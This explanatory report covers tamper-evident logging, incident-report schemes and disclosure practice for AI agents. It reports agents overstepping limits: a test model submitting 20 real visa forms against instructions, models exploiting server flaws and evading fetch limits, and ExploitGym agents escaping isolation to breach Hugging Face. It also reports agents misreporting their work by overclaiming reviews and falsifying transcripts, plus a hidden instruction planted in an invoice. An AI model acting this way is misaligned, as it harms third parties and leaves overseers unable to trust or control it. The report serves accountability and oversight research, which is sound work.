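To confirm that a payment belongs to a hash-chained log, an auditor who holds only the last hash has to recompute every hash from that payment to the end. A Merkle tree makes this check much quicker.

Suppose the log has four records. The logging program hashes each record, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together. It then hashes those two results to get a single hash, called the root, which the company sends to the auditor.

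To prove later that the third record is in the log, the company gives the auditor that record, the hash of the fourth record and the joint hash of the first two. The auditor hashes the third record, combines the result with the fourth record's hash, combines that with the joint hash, and checks that the final hash matches the root. The auditor does not need to see the other three records.

Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Four records need two hashes, eight need three, and 1,048,576 (2^20) need 20. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a proof with 20 hashes is 640 bytes. The invoice agent would take more than seven years to make 1,048,576 payments, but the coding agents that BeyondTrust studied asked to run more commands than that in four weeks.

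A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has the same well-established structure.

Someone outside the company still has to hold the root. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an operator who runs an append-only log on its own systems may get tamper evidence, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that publishes its roots on a blockchain, a database that many parties hold copies of, so that a third party can check the log without relying on the company. A blockchain seems excessive for one company's invoices, since an auditor who keeps the roots in dated emails would serve much the same purpose.

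### What an intact log leaves open

If the root matches, the auditor knows that the records existed when the company sent the root, that they were in this order and that nobody has changed them since. The records may still be false, because the root would also match if the harness had written down the wrong figure, £4,800, in the first place. The log may also be incomplete, because the root can match even if the logging program never received some entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal.

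*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log outside the harness flagged all 28. The experiment doesn't measure how often real logs are wrong, but the hash chain's result is expected because a hash chain only detects changes made after the hashes are computed.

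The paper also shows that disproving a claim about an agent takes less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the company claims that its agent never paid an account the manager had not approved. One bank record of such a payment and the complete list of approved accounts would disprove this. To support the claim, the company needs an independent record that would have included any such payment. Its own signed log is not enough, because the log would pass every check even if the payment were missing from it. A buyer offered a "verified audit trail" should therefore ask who would have noticed a missing entry.

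### The "Right to History" system

When a company runs an agent, an auditor can ask the company for its log, but there may be no provider to keep one if the agent runs on a person's own computer. Zhang's *Right to History* addresses this second case. It argues that people have a right to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware, much as they have a right to see the data that organisations hold about them.

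Zhang built a program called PunkGo to keep such a record. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks whether the agent may act on that file or system and counts the action against a budget that limits how much the agent can do. PunkGo then adds the event to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. The owner can make certain actions wait for approval. PunkGo logs both the request and the owner's answer, so the record covers what a person authorised as well as what the agent did.

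Zhang tested whether PunkGo detects tampering by submitting five actions and then altering the third directly in the database. The recomputed hash no longer matched and the proof failed, as it should. On a desktop computer, a typical action took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to process, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second, so it could log a night's invoices in roughly one second. A proof for one record among 10,000 needed 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

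PunkGo worked poorly with larger logs. It loads every hash before building a proof, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because filling the log took too long. Better code should fix this, but a company with as many commands as BeyondTrust counted could not use the current version.

The record is also incomplete because it omits refused actions. In another test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions. PunkGo recorded the 15 permitted actions, refused the other five and logged nothing about them. Zhang chose this design and says that an owner could add logging of refusals as an extension. This is the wrong default for reporting because it loses the refused attempts that operators should keep under the October guidance.

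The agent runs a command itself, then sends PunkGo hashes of the input and output and a code for success or failure. PunkGo checks the format of the hashes, but not whether they match any actual input or output. Zhang acknowledges that the log contains what agents claim to have done.

Anyone with full administrative control of the computer can stop PunkGo and rebuild the log from scratch. On a personal computer, that is usually the owner. PunkGo might therefore help an owner who distrusts an agent, but a bank in a dispute with the owner would have little reason to accept the log unless the owner had been sending roots to someone else all along. PunkGo can export roots, but Zhang has not yet connected it to an outside service.

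### Beyond the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log may also be able to change it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could alter logs to hide what it did, and that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack that doesn't show up in a report. Even without an attacker, an agent with permissions as broad as the PocketOS agent's might delete a folder of old logs to free up disk space.

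The company should therefore keep the log on a separate computer, with credentials that the agent does not have. The harness should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. It also helps if the person who runs the payment system does not run the log server, since that person may have a reason to hide entries when something goes wrong.

The company must also decide what happens when the log server fails. If payments continue, an attacker can avoid the log by disabling the server first, but if they stop, a faulty disk can delay every supplier's money. Stopping seems clearly better for payments to new accounts, though it may not be for a £40 phone bill.

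The bank's records are useful because the company cannot edit them. The bank creates them on its own computers from the messages it receives, and it has no stake in making the agent look reliable. If the company's log contains 400 payments and the bank statement contains 401, one payment is missing from the log. Accountants have long used this comparison, called reconciliation. Matching the entries is easier if both records include the same identifier for each payment, because the two computers' clocks may differ.

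Reconciliation works only when the action reaches somebody else's system. If the agent changes a spreadsheet on the company's server, the company controls both records. The bank's record also shows only what arrived, not the agent's instructions. If the agent logs in as the finance manager, the bank will record a payment by the finance manager. She could then take the blame for a payment she never saw, which is a good reason to give every agent its own login.

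### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed logging duties, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Six months may be too short if someone compromises an agent gradually.

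Pustozerova and colleagues point out that these articles prescribe no specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A provider could log only times and final outputs and argue that it had complied, even though an investigator could not tell from the log which tool the agent used or who had asked it to act. Having no fixed list leaves room for different kinds of system, and a list from 2024, when the EU adopted the Act, might already be out of date. But the log's usefulness then depends largely on the provider's judgement, at least until technical standards fill in the details.

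The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as lifts. An agent that only pays invoices would probably fall under neither annex. If the same company used an agent to screen job applicants, its logs would have to comply by December 2027.

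US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. The bill would require NIST to write standards within a year of enactment for how organisations verify what AI agents do on their systems and generate "tamper-proof" logs of those actions (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Organisations that deploy agents would also keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of them.

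*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, dates the bill's introduction to 9 September. Its summary of the bill includes the inventory, checks on who built and operates each agent, real-time monitoring and the power to revoke an agent's access at any time. The summary does not mention action logs, so they may be a smaller part of the bill than the inventory.

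The inventory alone would help with reporting, because a company cannot ask for the log of an agent it does not know it has. Employees can start agents without telling anyone, and vendors can build them into other software. Hashes make changes to a log detectable but do not prevent them, so NIST would do better to ask for "tamper-evident" logs than "tamper-proof" ones, with a copy of the root hash kept outside the organisation.

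The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Axios notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this session of Congress.

### Who may read the log

A log detailed enough for an investigator is also valuable to a thief. The invoice agent's log would contain suppliers' prices, the home addresses of sole traders and the company's instructions to the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident to force the victim to file a report that reveals confidential information. They recommend separating the evidence a company retains from the part it discloses.

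Access controls help limit each reader to the records they need. The finance manager needs to see the payments, and the security team needs the prompts and tool calls. An outside auditor may need only a few records, with their Merkle proofs. The company should also record who reads the log.

Redaction is harder, because blacking out a supplier's name changes the record, so its hash no longer matches. One solution is to hash each field separately, so the company can withhold the name and supply its hash instead. But a short field is easy to work out from its hash. A British bank account number has eight digits, so a computer can hash all 100 million possibilities and look for the match. To prevent this, the logging program must add a long random number to each field before hashing it, and the company must keep that number secret for any field it withholds.

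Another solution is to encrypt records before hashing them. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of events by default and lets the operator disclose them one at a time. The auditor can check that all the events are in order without being able to read them.

Encryption may also help with deletion. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their data, while an append-only log is supposed to keep everything. Zhang proposes encrypting each person's entries with a separate key. If the company destroys the key, nobody can read those entries, but the hashes still match because the program computed them from the encrypted text. PunkGo does not do this yet. Zhang also suggests that a legal duty to keep logs may override an erasure request, but leaves the full legal analysis to others.

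Destroying a key also destroys evidence, so a manager who wanted to hide the £48,000 payment could delete the key to the supplier's records and call it a privacy request. The company should require a second person to approve each deletion, and should suspend deletion of the keys to any records that an open investigation might need.

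## What a report should contain

An investigator with an intact log can reconstruct the £48,000 payment, but the finance manager and the supplier would struggle to learn much from its hundreds of entries. Somebody has to turn them into a report that answers seven questions. With a few invented details, the answers might be:

1. What did the agent do? It paid £48,000 to an account the company had never used before.
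2. Who gave it the authority? The finance manager, who let it pay any invoice that matched a purchase order.
3. Which limit did it cross? None. A check on changed bank details would have stopped the payment, but the manager had switched it off in March.
4. What was the effect? The company lost £48,000 and still owes the supplier.
5. What caused it? A fraudster's email on Monday led the agent to save a false note about the supplier's bank details, and the agent relied on that note on Thursday.
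6. What has anyone done to repair it? The manager rang the bank at 9.20, and the bank froze £11,000 that the fraudster had not yet moved.
7. Who answers for it? The manager answers for the setting, and the director who let the agent run overnight answers for the lack of any way to stop it.

The log provides the first answer and the saved note, but someone has to talk to the manager, the bank and the directors to get the rest.

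A summary can also be too short. "The agent paid 400 invoices" may be true, but it doesn't identify the payment that mattered. Shi and DiFranzo use the term "compression" for this problem, in which the user receives a concise result after the agent has taken many steps and cannot see where the decisive step occurred.

### Three published schemes

Researchers have proposed several lists of what people need to know about an agent's actions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, concentrate on the cause. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain that may begin with an organisation's habits and finish with one person's slip. They look for three kinds of cause:

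- System factors are the same every time the agent runs. They include its training, its standing instructions and the harness.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

In the invoice case, the harness let the agent save notes from unverified emails (a system factor), a fraudster sent such an email (a contextual factor), and the agent mistook it for a genuine change of bank details (a cognitive error). Each cause has a different possible fix. The software vendor can restrict what the agent saves, the company can filter its email, and the developer can train the model to be more suspicious.

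Ezell and colleagues admit that these categories overlap, and finding the cause can be difficult even for the developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. A report should therefore have room for uncertain causes.

Pustozerova and colleagues focus on attacks. Of the 17 fields in their table, six cover the agent and its trajectory (the whole sequence of its steps in one task), seven cover its capabilities, and four cover any other agents it works with. The previous section applied the main fields to the £48,000 payment. They say they go beyond Ezell and colleagues by recording what the agent read from and wrote to memory, how one agent delegated work to another, and where the trust boundaries lay. A trust boundary determines, for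 example, whether the agent may accept new bank details from an email or only from the company's own supplier list.

None of the 17 fields covers the harm, the repair or the official who has to answer for the action. This gap is less serious than it sounds because Pustozerova and colleagues want organisations to add the fields to existing reporting forms. A company that used the table as its whole form would describe its agent in detail but not record the missing £48,000.

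Shi and DiFranzo examine whether anyone could have stopped, checked or corrected the action. They follow a single act through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. Validation means checking the result with evidence sufficiently independent of the agent. Contestation means a user or affected party can challenge the action and get a review.

They argue that the stages have to connect for the same act. The invoice company had a permission, an action and a trace, but the manager had switched off the only checkpoint, nobody validated the payment until morning, and the supplier couldn't contest a payment it didn't know about.

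The table sets the three schemes against the seven questions.

| Question | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues | Shi and DiFranzo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Activity logs and information about the tools | Exact tool calls and responses, messages, data read and written | The step that changed something, and its trace |
| Authority | The user's request and the standing instructions | The agent's identity, the chain of delegation and its level of autonomy | Who authorised the action, and within what scope |
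| Limit crossed | Conflicting instructions or excessive access, as possible causes | Trust boundaries | The scope of the permission, and the checkpoint |
| Effect | Harm, as part of the definition of an incident | No field | Validation of the result |
| Cause | System, contextual and cognitive factors | Evidence such as memory, reasoning text and the origin of data | No stage |
| Repair | Corrective actions that suit each cause | No field | Recovery |
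| Person answerable | The parties who could correct each cause | Whoever started the chain of delegation | Who gave permission, and who reviews a challenge |

All three schemes cover what the agent did with its tools and the instructions or permissions behind it. They differ mainly on what happens after the act. A company could reasonably combine them by answering the seven questions on the first page, keeping the 17 fields as evidence, and using the three kinds of cause to organise the investigation.

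All three are proposals rather than trials. Pustozerova and colleagues call their scheme preliminary, and Shi and DiFranzo say theirs does not certify safety or predict incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists the purposes of incident reports, and the information those purposes require, as an open question. In a simple trial, researchers could give one group of reviewers the raw logs of fifty incidents and another group the seven answers, then count the errors each group found in an hour.

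### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts unintended actions by Claude models into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using URL-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages.

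Anthropic did not name the organisations involved. The State Department separately said that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that Anthropic's post does not identify the agency that received the form, so linking the two statements is an inference.

Either of two cases in the post could be the visa applications, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes both. In one, an unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form, but submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation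 page. Hoefer's account uses the practice-copy explanation. That is plausible, but the number of applications doesn't show which case it was, because Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the research model also submitted its form several times in one evaluation.

The effects are clearer. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* cites a spokesman who said that all the applications were incomplete and the department did not process them. Sky TG24's *Modello IA di Anthropic invia falsa segnalazione su omicidio irrisolto* (2026) reports that the department also said the model had never compromised or hacked its systems.

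The table shows a report filled in from public statements. "Known" means that Anthropic or the US government has stated the information publicly, which is weaker than independent proof.

| Question | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model do? | It submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, 19 in August and one in May | Known |
| In which years? | May 2026 for the single application, and August of either 2025 or 2026 for the other 19 | Unknown, because news reports conflict |
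| Which model was it? | A test model from Anthropic | Known |
| | The unreleased research model, or Claude Haiku 4.5 | Inferred |
| Who gave it the authority? | Anthropic, which ran the tests | Known |
| | The person who approved the task and the internet access | Unknown |
| Which limit did it cross? | An instruction to use a practice copy, or to stop before submitting | Inferred |
| What was the effect? | The department processed no applications and found no compromised systems | Known |
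| | Any real person's details on the forms, and the staff time they took up | Unknown |
| What caused it? | The practice copy was unavailable, or the model expected another confirmation page | Inferred |
| How did the company find out? | It discovered the incidents in late September | Known |
| | It found this one in a review of test transcripts that began in July | Inferred |
| What has anyone done to repair it? | Anthropic told the department on 8 October and cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations | Known |
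| | Deletion of the forms by the department | Unknown |
| Who answers for it? | Anthropic, as a company | Known |
| | A named person inside it | Unknown |

Sources disagree about the year in which 19 of the 20 visa applications were submitted, which affects how Anthropic's monitoring is judged. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates the first application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. On that timeline, Anthropic missed an early warning. PJ Media dates the 19 to August 2025. If that is right, they went unnoticed for about thirteen months, and the monitoring looks much worse. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the 20 submission times.

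The cause matters because the two explanations require different fixes. If the practice copy failed, the test designers need a more reliable copy, and the model needs to be trained to stop when its assigned website is missing. If the model predicted that another confirmation page would appear, a reliable copy would not have helped, and the harness should block the final click. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, called Anthropic's disclosures insufficient and asked it to investigate the causes more deeply, according to the Vietnamese news report *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*. Her criticism seems fair in the case of the visa applications.

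A report should also keep facts apart from judgements. Anthropic wrote that its cases had "minimal real-world impact". In a statement quoted by NDTV Profit, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety, called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both descriptions cover more than the visa applications. Fraud normally involves an intention to deceive, and neither explanation for the forms includes one. "Minimal real-world impact" doesn't show how long the department's staff spent on the forms. A reader can judge either description against the number of forms, their contents and what the department had to do about them.

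Pustozerova and colleagues warn that there may be no single truth about what happened between people and an agent. If the department disagreed with Anthropic's account, the report could include the department's objection next to the disputed entry, with the evidence for each side.

### A first notice and a final report

The State Department didn't need to know why the model submitted the applications in order to find and discard them. A first notice should help its recipient act, so it can be short and can leave the cause blank. (The legal deadlines for each stage come in a later section.) Anthropic's first notice might have read:

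> An AI model our company was testing submitted 20 nonimmigrant visa applications through your public web form. No person was applying, so please do not process them. The attached list gives the time of each submission. We discovered the applications in late September and have disconnected the test from the internet. We do not yet know why the model used your website, or whether any form contains a real person's details. [Name] is in charge of our response, can answer questions on [telephone number], and will write again by [date].

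The admission about personal details is as useful as the list of times. If the company left it out, the department might assume that someone had checked.

A company that reports early will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic disclosed three hacking incidents on 30 July 2026, after a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it found that the search had missed a set from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

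Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first disclosure was still worth making, since three organisations learned about break-ins weeks earlier than if Anthropic had waited for the larger search. But a reader in July could easily have taken "three incidents" as the final total. In a first notice, the company should state what it has searched and how, and in a later report it should list every statement that has changed. If it replaces the old figure without saying so, some readers will think there were three incidents and others will think there were four.

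The final report has to explain the cause. Investigators sometimes use a fault tree, which starts with the event and works backwards through the conditions that produced it. The tree distinguishes conditions that had to hold together from those where any one was enough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes work by Mylius (2024) that used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports for this kind of analysis.

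For a visa application to reach the department, three conditions had to hold together:

- the model had live internet access
- nothing in the harness blocked the submission
- the model clicked "submit", either because it had lost the practice copy or because it expected another confirmation page

Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the submission, so Anthropic could cut off internet access before it knew why the model had clicked. HuffPost quotes Anthropic as saying that the cut-off will last until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring reliably detect such behaviour. This works well in a laboratory, but a customer who wants an agent to book flights cannot disconnect it from the internet, so the most valuable part of the report for that customer is the reason for the click.

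Investigators can test a suspected cause by rerunning the task on an imitation website. Suppose they make the practice copy of the form fail in 100 runs and leave it working in another 100. If the model looks for the real form in 30 of the first 100 runs and in none of the others, the failure is very probably a cause. If the model never looks for it in either group, they should examine the other explanation.

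After the hacking incidents, Anthropic ran a similar test to see whether the models had attacked because they believed their instructions, which said they were in a simulation without internet access. The researchers edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm had become more likely but attacked anyway, so belief in a simulation can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on its analysis. The test is a good example of what a final report can offer that a first notice can't, although it covered only one transcript and the developer chose which changes to make.

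### Different versions for different readers

Few people would read all of a final report on the visa applications, and some readers should not see all of it. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each kind of reader a separate view of the same record.

The department's web team needs the submission times. Anthropic's engineers need the full trajectory, including what the page looked like just before the model clicked. An auditor needs the exact model version, its permissions and the name of whoever approved the test. Other developers need the cause and the repair so they can check their own practice forms. If the model put a real person's name on a form, that person needs to know what the model submitted, which company was responsible and how to correct the record, but doesn't need the model's 200 previous steps.

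These versions should all carry the same incident number. Shi and DiFranzo make the same point about action identifiers. In the visa case, if Anthropic's post and the State Department's statement had used a common number, readers would know which of the two form cases was which, and Anthropic would not have had to name the department.

Separate versions also make it easier to give readers conflicting accounts. A company might tell the department that its test designers made a mistake, and tell its customers that the model behaved unpredictably. An auditor who can read every version should compare them for contradictions.

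### What to leave out of the public version

Some details in a report would help an attacker. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool. According to Search Engine Journal, the model found a script on the server that would return any file on request, used it to read the script's own code, and discovered a flaw that let it run commands. If Anthropic had named the university before anyone fixed the flaw, a reader could have repeated the attack.

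Anthropic says it left out names to avoid exposing weaknesses and because the organisations had asked it to, and that it gave less detail about each case for the same reason. That is a good reason to withhold the university's name and the exact commands. Sky TG24 notes that the company also did not give the number of incidents. The reason is weaker there, because an attacker could learn nothing about anyone's server from the total.

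A company can put such details in a restricted annex, a separate part of the report that is open only to named recipients who need them. For the university, the public version could report that a model had exploited a flaw in a file-copying script. The annex would contain the script's address and the commands, and would go to the university and to whoever supervises the developer. Once the university had repaired the flaw, Anthropic could publish more.

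Annexes also protect personal data. A visa form can contain a passport number and a home address, so the public version should give the number of forms but none of their contents. Even the department's copy of the annex needs only enough information to find each application.

A company might put embarrassing facts in the annex and call them sensitive. The public version should therefore list what the annex contains and who holds it, for example "model version and approval record, held by the auditor". For each item it withholds, the company should have to say whom publication would harm. It could withhold a script because an attacker could use it, but not a fact just because customers might think less of the company. Someone outside the company must be able to read the annex and challenge these explanations.

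Pustozerova and colleagues point out that too little protection is also a problem, because organisations report less when they fear for their trade secrets. They suggest different levels of detail depending on whether a report is for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce the incident, or for a court. For standardised reports, they prefer fixed categories to free text, with each category broad enough to cover many incidents. "An AI model submitted a form on a government website" could describe several cases, unlike "19 visa applications in August".

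A report that gives only categories would leave out what other developers could learn from the incident. They can do something about "the practice copy failed to load", but not much about "form submission, government". A sentence or two on the cause would usually identify nobody, so including it seems worth the small risk.

Publishing only totals or averages can still reveal a company's losses. Suppose a regulator publishes the average loss in an industry as soon as it has five reports. A company files four false reports of £10,000 each and waits for a competitor to file the fifth. If the published average is £20,000, the five losses total £100,000, so the company can work out that its competitor lost £60,000. Pustozerova and colleagues warn of this kind of trick, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Checking who files each report would make it harder, as would adding a little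 random noise to the published figures.

Companies will be tempted to have an agent write the reports, which creates another way to leak information. The writing agent would read a log of everything the agent being reported on had read, and that log might include a fraudster's invoice with a hidden instruction to list all the company's suppliers in the report. A person should check the public version against the list of withheld items before the company releases it. The writing agent should have access only to the records the report needs.

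## Whether the account can be believed

A report can answer all seven questions and still be false. Suppose the invoice agent writes the finance manager's morning report, and one line reads "All 400 payments checked against the supplier list." The manager can't tell from the wording whether the agent made 400 checks, or made none and wrote the line because reports of this kind usually contain one.

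### Who wrote the report

During a run, the agent has the most detailed information about it, because its context holds the invoices, tool calls and responses. It has no job or reputation to protect, but its training may have rewarded answers that sound finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that current rewards may favour correct code and claims of completion, while faithful reporting is harder to measure.

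The company that runs the agent can read the full log, question its staff and look up earlier warnings. But it also wants to keep customers and avoid lawsuits, so it may have a strong incentive to leave out any warnings it ignored.

An outside investigator has no mistakes of its own to hide, but it usually sees only what the company hands over. An investigator that depends on the company's goodwill for the next investigation also has a reason to word its findings gently.

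In the invoice case, the agent would not report that the check on changed bank details was disabled, because the setting never appeared in its context. The manager might leave this out to protect her job, and an investigator might miss it because nobody supplied the history of the settings page. The three reports would then agree, and a reader could easily mistake that for confirmation.

### How often agents misreport their own work

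*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on review tasks that required them to read certain files. The researchers planted defects in the material and compared each agent's final report with what it had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread.

Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the runs in which the agent skipped files ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. For a model that skipped files at the average rate, that is roughly 400 to 650 misleading reports in every 1,000 runs. When an agent overclaimed, it was also more likely to miss the planted defects than when it touched every file.

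These rates come from tasks with several files to read, and an agent that handles one invoice at a time may do much better. Still, a manager should not treat an agent's statement "I have reviewed everything" as evidence that it did.

The study of coding agents defines unfaithful reporting as false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results. In one case, a user complained that tables were missing from a database. The agent reported a fix, but its code discarded all the instructions for setting up the tables. Such claims can also mislead other agents. If the invoice agent asks a second agent to check an account number, and the second agent falsely reports doing so, the invoice agent may send the money.

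*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* starts its search for examples with conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. This is a sensible way to learn what kinds of false claims agents make, but it can't show how common they are, because it misses every false claim that the user believed. It may also include some true claims, since an agent may back down when a user wrongly accuses it.

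A false report may simply be a mistake, as when an agent with a very long context loses track of which files it opened. To call a report deceptive, researchers need some sign that the agent had the right information and gave a false account anyway. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, counts deceptive behaviour in about 25 of 44 incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Five involved actions that could fool users even on closer review.

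One example comes from an Anthropic system card, a document describing a developer's tests of a new model. An agent that had cheated on a task widened a confidence interval to make the solution "look plausible". This looks like deception rather than a slip because the agent's written reasoning referred to human review, though such reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a model is doing. METR's figure of 25 in 44 comes from cases that had already gone wrong, so it is not the rate of deception in ordinary work.

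The difference between error and deception matters most to the developer. The developer can fix some errors by having the harness list the files the agent opened, but may need to change the model's training to reduce deception. In both cases, the manager should compare the report with the log.

### Two reports on one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents taking the test were supposed to be unable to contact each other or reach the internet, but they did both. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, and they broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July.

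Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day. It then investigated itself and invited METR to study the agents' behaviour independently. Both reports came out on 26 August.

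OpenAI's technical report includes several facts that embarrass the company. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a running ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings.

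So a company's account of itself can be fairly frank, but this one is vaguer about people. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response in early July. But the same report shows that responders had already linked the June alert to agents using a message board. Someone who knew this either did not tell the leaders or did not make the danger clear to them. The report doesn't identify that person or explain what happened to the warning. A forum in Bovens's sense would ask about both, but METR could not, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the investigation.

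### How METR pieced the story together

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's premises and spoke with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

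OpenAI originally planned a single visit. The table shows how much the next two changed.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Nothing with confidence, because it did not know how complete the set was |
| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 in all | The set held only a minority of the relevant activity, about 30% by OpenAI's later estimate |
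| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The set held a little over 90% of the activity on the message board, and agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

METR used a random check to discover how much was missing. It picked 100 messages from the board at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It found three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran a larger version of the check, which produced the 30% estimate. After the last delivery of transcripts, METR drew another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believed it had found the agents that wrote six more.

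The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. For instance, if an agent saw 10.00 at step 100 and 11.00 at step 160, METR would estimate 10.30 for step 130. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so that METR could test the method.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents used the message board, that they sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The 70,000 figure is the firmest, because METR had the messages and could count them. The 700 figure depends on how the agents were classified by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR used to read the transcripts. The model labelled an agent as a participant if the agent attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly in support of the attack, such as searching for leaked login details. A stricter definition would give a smaller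 number. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation.

### Where the two reports differ

| Subject | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Motive for the attack | To find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the scoring program worked |
| Falsified records | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contained falsified tool calls |
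| Tasks with no solution | No model has ever solved 22% of them | The test's authors estimate that 30–40% are impossible in the intended way |
| Period covered | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, as OpenAI specified |

The first public accounts of the motive matched OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR had analysis agents examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or in transcripts of earlier attempts. In the analysis, the scoring program was the main interest for about 60 agents, and solutions or transcripts were the main interest for about 30. METR adds that the two motives were often hard to separate and that it had no time to check the labels carefully.

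The disagreement is therefore mostly about emphasis, but it affects what the fix should be. If OpenAI kept every solution out of reach, agents would have less reason to break into any system for answers, but as much reason as before to break in to find out how a program would score them.

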